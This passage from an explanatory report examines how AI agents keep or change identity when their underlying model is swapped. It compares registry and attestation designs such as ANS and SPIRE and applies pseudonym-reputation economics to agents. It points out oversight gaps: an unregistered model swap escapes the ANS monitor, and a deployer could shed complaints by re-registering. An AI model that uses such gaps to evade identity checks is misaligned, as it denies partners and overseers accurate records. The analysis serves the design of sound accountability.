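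Existing identity software often leaves out the model as well. SPIRE, a program that issues identities to running software, checks properties such as the user account, the container image and the cloud machine before it issues a certificate. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses the underlying standard in production. If the retailer keeps the model's name in a separate settings file, changing the model alters none of these properties and the agent keeps its identity. If the name is part of the container image, a check of the image will fail until an administrator registers the new one. Where the retailer stores the model's name could therefore determine whether anyone has to approve the change.

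*Governable Individuals* makes a broader case for lasting identities, and four of its authors also worked on ICAN-DEPLOY. In it, Qin and colleagues criticise designs that attest to an agent again whenever its state changes, citing Jiang and Wang's draft as an example. They argue that such designs keep the evidence fresh but give up the persistent principal, the lasting party to whom the operator gave authority. In the retailer's case, a fresh attestation would show what is running today but not whether it is the agent the retailer authorised in March. This is true, but Jiang and Wang wanted to check an agent's state before a risky action, not to define its identity. A deployer can use such checks together with a lasting name.

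In their own proposal, the identity is the hash of a contract that sets out what the agent is for, what it may do, which capabilities it has and who may update it. The agent can learn and improve within the contract without changing the hash. Any change that would widen the contract needs the operator's signature, and signing produces a new hash and a public log entry. A change of model supplier needs a signature, so the retailer would have to sign to move from Claude to Gemini.

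The proposal is less clear about a move from one Claude model to the next. It allows trial updates of the model without a new hash, but it also requires a signature for a change in "which substrate serves its mind". A deployer that adopted it would have to settle this in the contract.

Qin and colleagues base identity on signatures partly because tests cannot prove which model is running. They put 24 questions about governance to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, and both models gave the same answer to every question. The researchers acknowledge that a larger or harder set of questions might well distinguish the two. Another pair of models could still match on that set. The researchers disclose that they built the software they use as an example. They know of no study that has followed one agent through its whole life with and without such controls. They also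 worry that an operator who has to sign too often will stop paying attention, and suggest lighter approval for routine changes within agreed limits.

### A lasting name with a credential for each build

A deployer can also separate the two functions of an identity by giving the deployment one permanent identifier, which shows who is responsible for it, and giving each build its own credential. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft by engineers from GoDaddy, Cisco and other organisations, proposes the most detailed version of this approach.

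In ANS, an agent's permanent address is an internet domain, such as one the retailer uses for customer support. A registration authority checks that the retailer controls the domain. Every change to the agent's software or capabilities requires a new version number and a new registration. The agent keeps the same certificate for its domain, but the authority issues a new certificate for each version. A public log that nobody can alter records each registration, with a link to the version it replaces.

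The retailer's agent might be version 1.0.0 on Sonnet 4.5 and version 2.0.0 on Sonnet 5.5, both at the same domain. Partners could still recognise the agent by its domain, and an investigator could follow the links from each version back to the previous one. The payment company could let any version check the status of a refund but accept payout-account changes only from versions it has approved. Under ANS, partners make such decisions themselves, so the deployer and its partners have to agree that permissions belong to the version and not to the domain.

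Courtney and colleagues give the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. However, the log proves only which version the supplier declared. If the retailer changes the model without registering a new version, the old certificate remains valid. The ANS monitor compares the agent's public records with the log, so it would miss a swap that left those records unchanged.

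Registering a version doesn't require any tests either, so a new version number isn't evidence of quality. A developer can register one with a single command. Courtney and colleagues leave audits and assessments of behaviour to other organisations, which can attach their findings to the agent's record.

Other proposals also keep a permanent identifier and update the records or credentials attached to it. Under *SMCP*, an agent keeps its identity code after a significant change, while the registry updates its entry and may issue new credentials. *TessIndex* (2026), a registry for agents and the services they use, gives each update its own hash and version number so customers can later find out which version they dealt with. *SoulAuth* (2026), an identity system for people and long-lived agents, states as a principle that replacing a credential does not replace the identity. Zhao and Zhao also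 treat the model as a replaceable part of a lasting agent, and count only an independently governed copy as a new agent.

Many of these designs would therefore keep the retailer's agent under its old name after the swap. This conflicts less with a fresh grant of permissions than it first appears, because the payout accounts are protected by the old permissions lapsing. The retailer could keep the name, issue a new credential for the build on Sonnet 5.5 and let the old credential expire. Partners would then have less work to do, and customers might not have to consent again if the courier ties their consent to the lasting name. The supervised stage would cost the same.

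### When a new name is cheap

A lasting name also guards against misuse of new identities. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick study what happens when anyone can drop a bad reputation by taking a new name. In their model, strangers meet repeatedly in pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see what a player has done under their current name, but a new name is free.

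If people trusted newcomers fully, a cheat could take the profit, change names and start again. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they have built up a good record. A cheat who changes names then has to go through this again, which makes cheating less attractive, but honest newcomers have to go through it too. Friedman and Resnick prove that, under their assumptions, no other arrangement achieves much more cooperation, so some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when names are easy to change.

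They also consider two ways to avoid that loss. An entry fee would let people trust newcomers, but it would keep out some who have little to gain from taking part. Alternatively, a trusted body could give each person a single name that cannot be replaced, without revealing who is behind it.

New names for agents are easy to create. Kantara Initiative notes that operators can quickly create huge numbers of agents, and that agents can be copied or have no identification at all. *Governable Individuals*, by Qin and colleagues, cites a 2026 paper in which Hu, Rong and Van Kleek say that language-model agents lack the grounding that reputation mechanisms need.

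The deployer has the incentive to change an agent's name. A retailer whose agent had sent money to the wrong accounts could announce a model upgrade, issue a new identity and present the agent to its partners as new, with no complaints against it. The link between the old and new records prevents this if partners can see it and the retailer cannot remove it.

ANS attaches reputation to the domain, so a new version number does not erase old complaints. The retailer could still escape them by registering another domain. To guard against this, Courtney and colleagues allow an agent's record to include a legal entity identifier, a code that identifies a company across all its domains. The code is optional, so a partner that cares about an agent's history would have to insist on it. If a different operator takes over the domain, the authority must revoke the earlier registration once it detects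 the change.

However, the new version inherits a good record as easily as a bad one. If the payment company trusts the retailer's domain because version 1.0.0 handled 50,000 refunds correctly, version 2.0.0 benefits from that trust before it has issued any refunds. This is another case of identity drift, in which the new version inherits a reputation score instead of a permission. The payment company could keep complaints on the domain's record and still give each new version low limits, such as refunds of up to $50 without approval in the first month.

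An honest retailer would then have to repeat the trial after every model retirement, although it did nothing wrong and did not choose the date. Each swap would cost it $12,000 in review time, so it might reasonably ask for a shorter trial after several upgrades without trouble. That history is evidence of how carefully the retailer tests its replacements, and would justify somewhat higher starting limits. It is much weaker evidence of how Sonnet 5.5 will respond to a caller who wants to change someone else's payout account.
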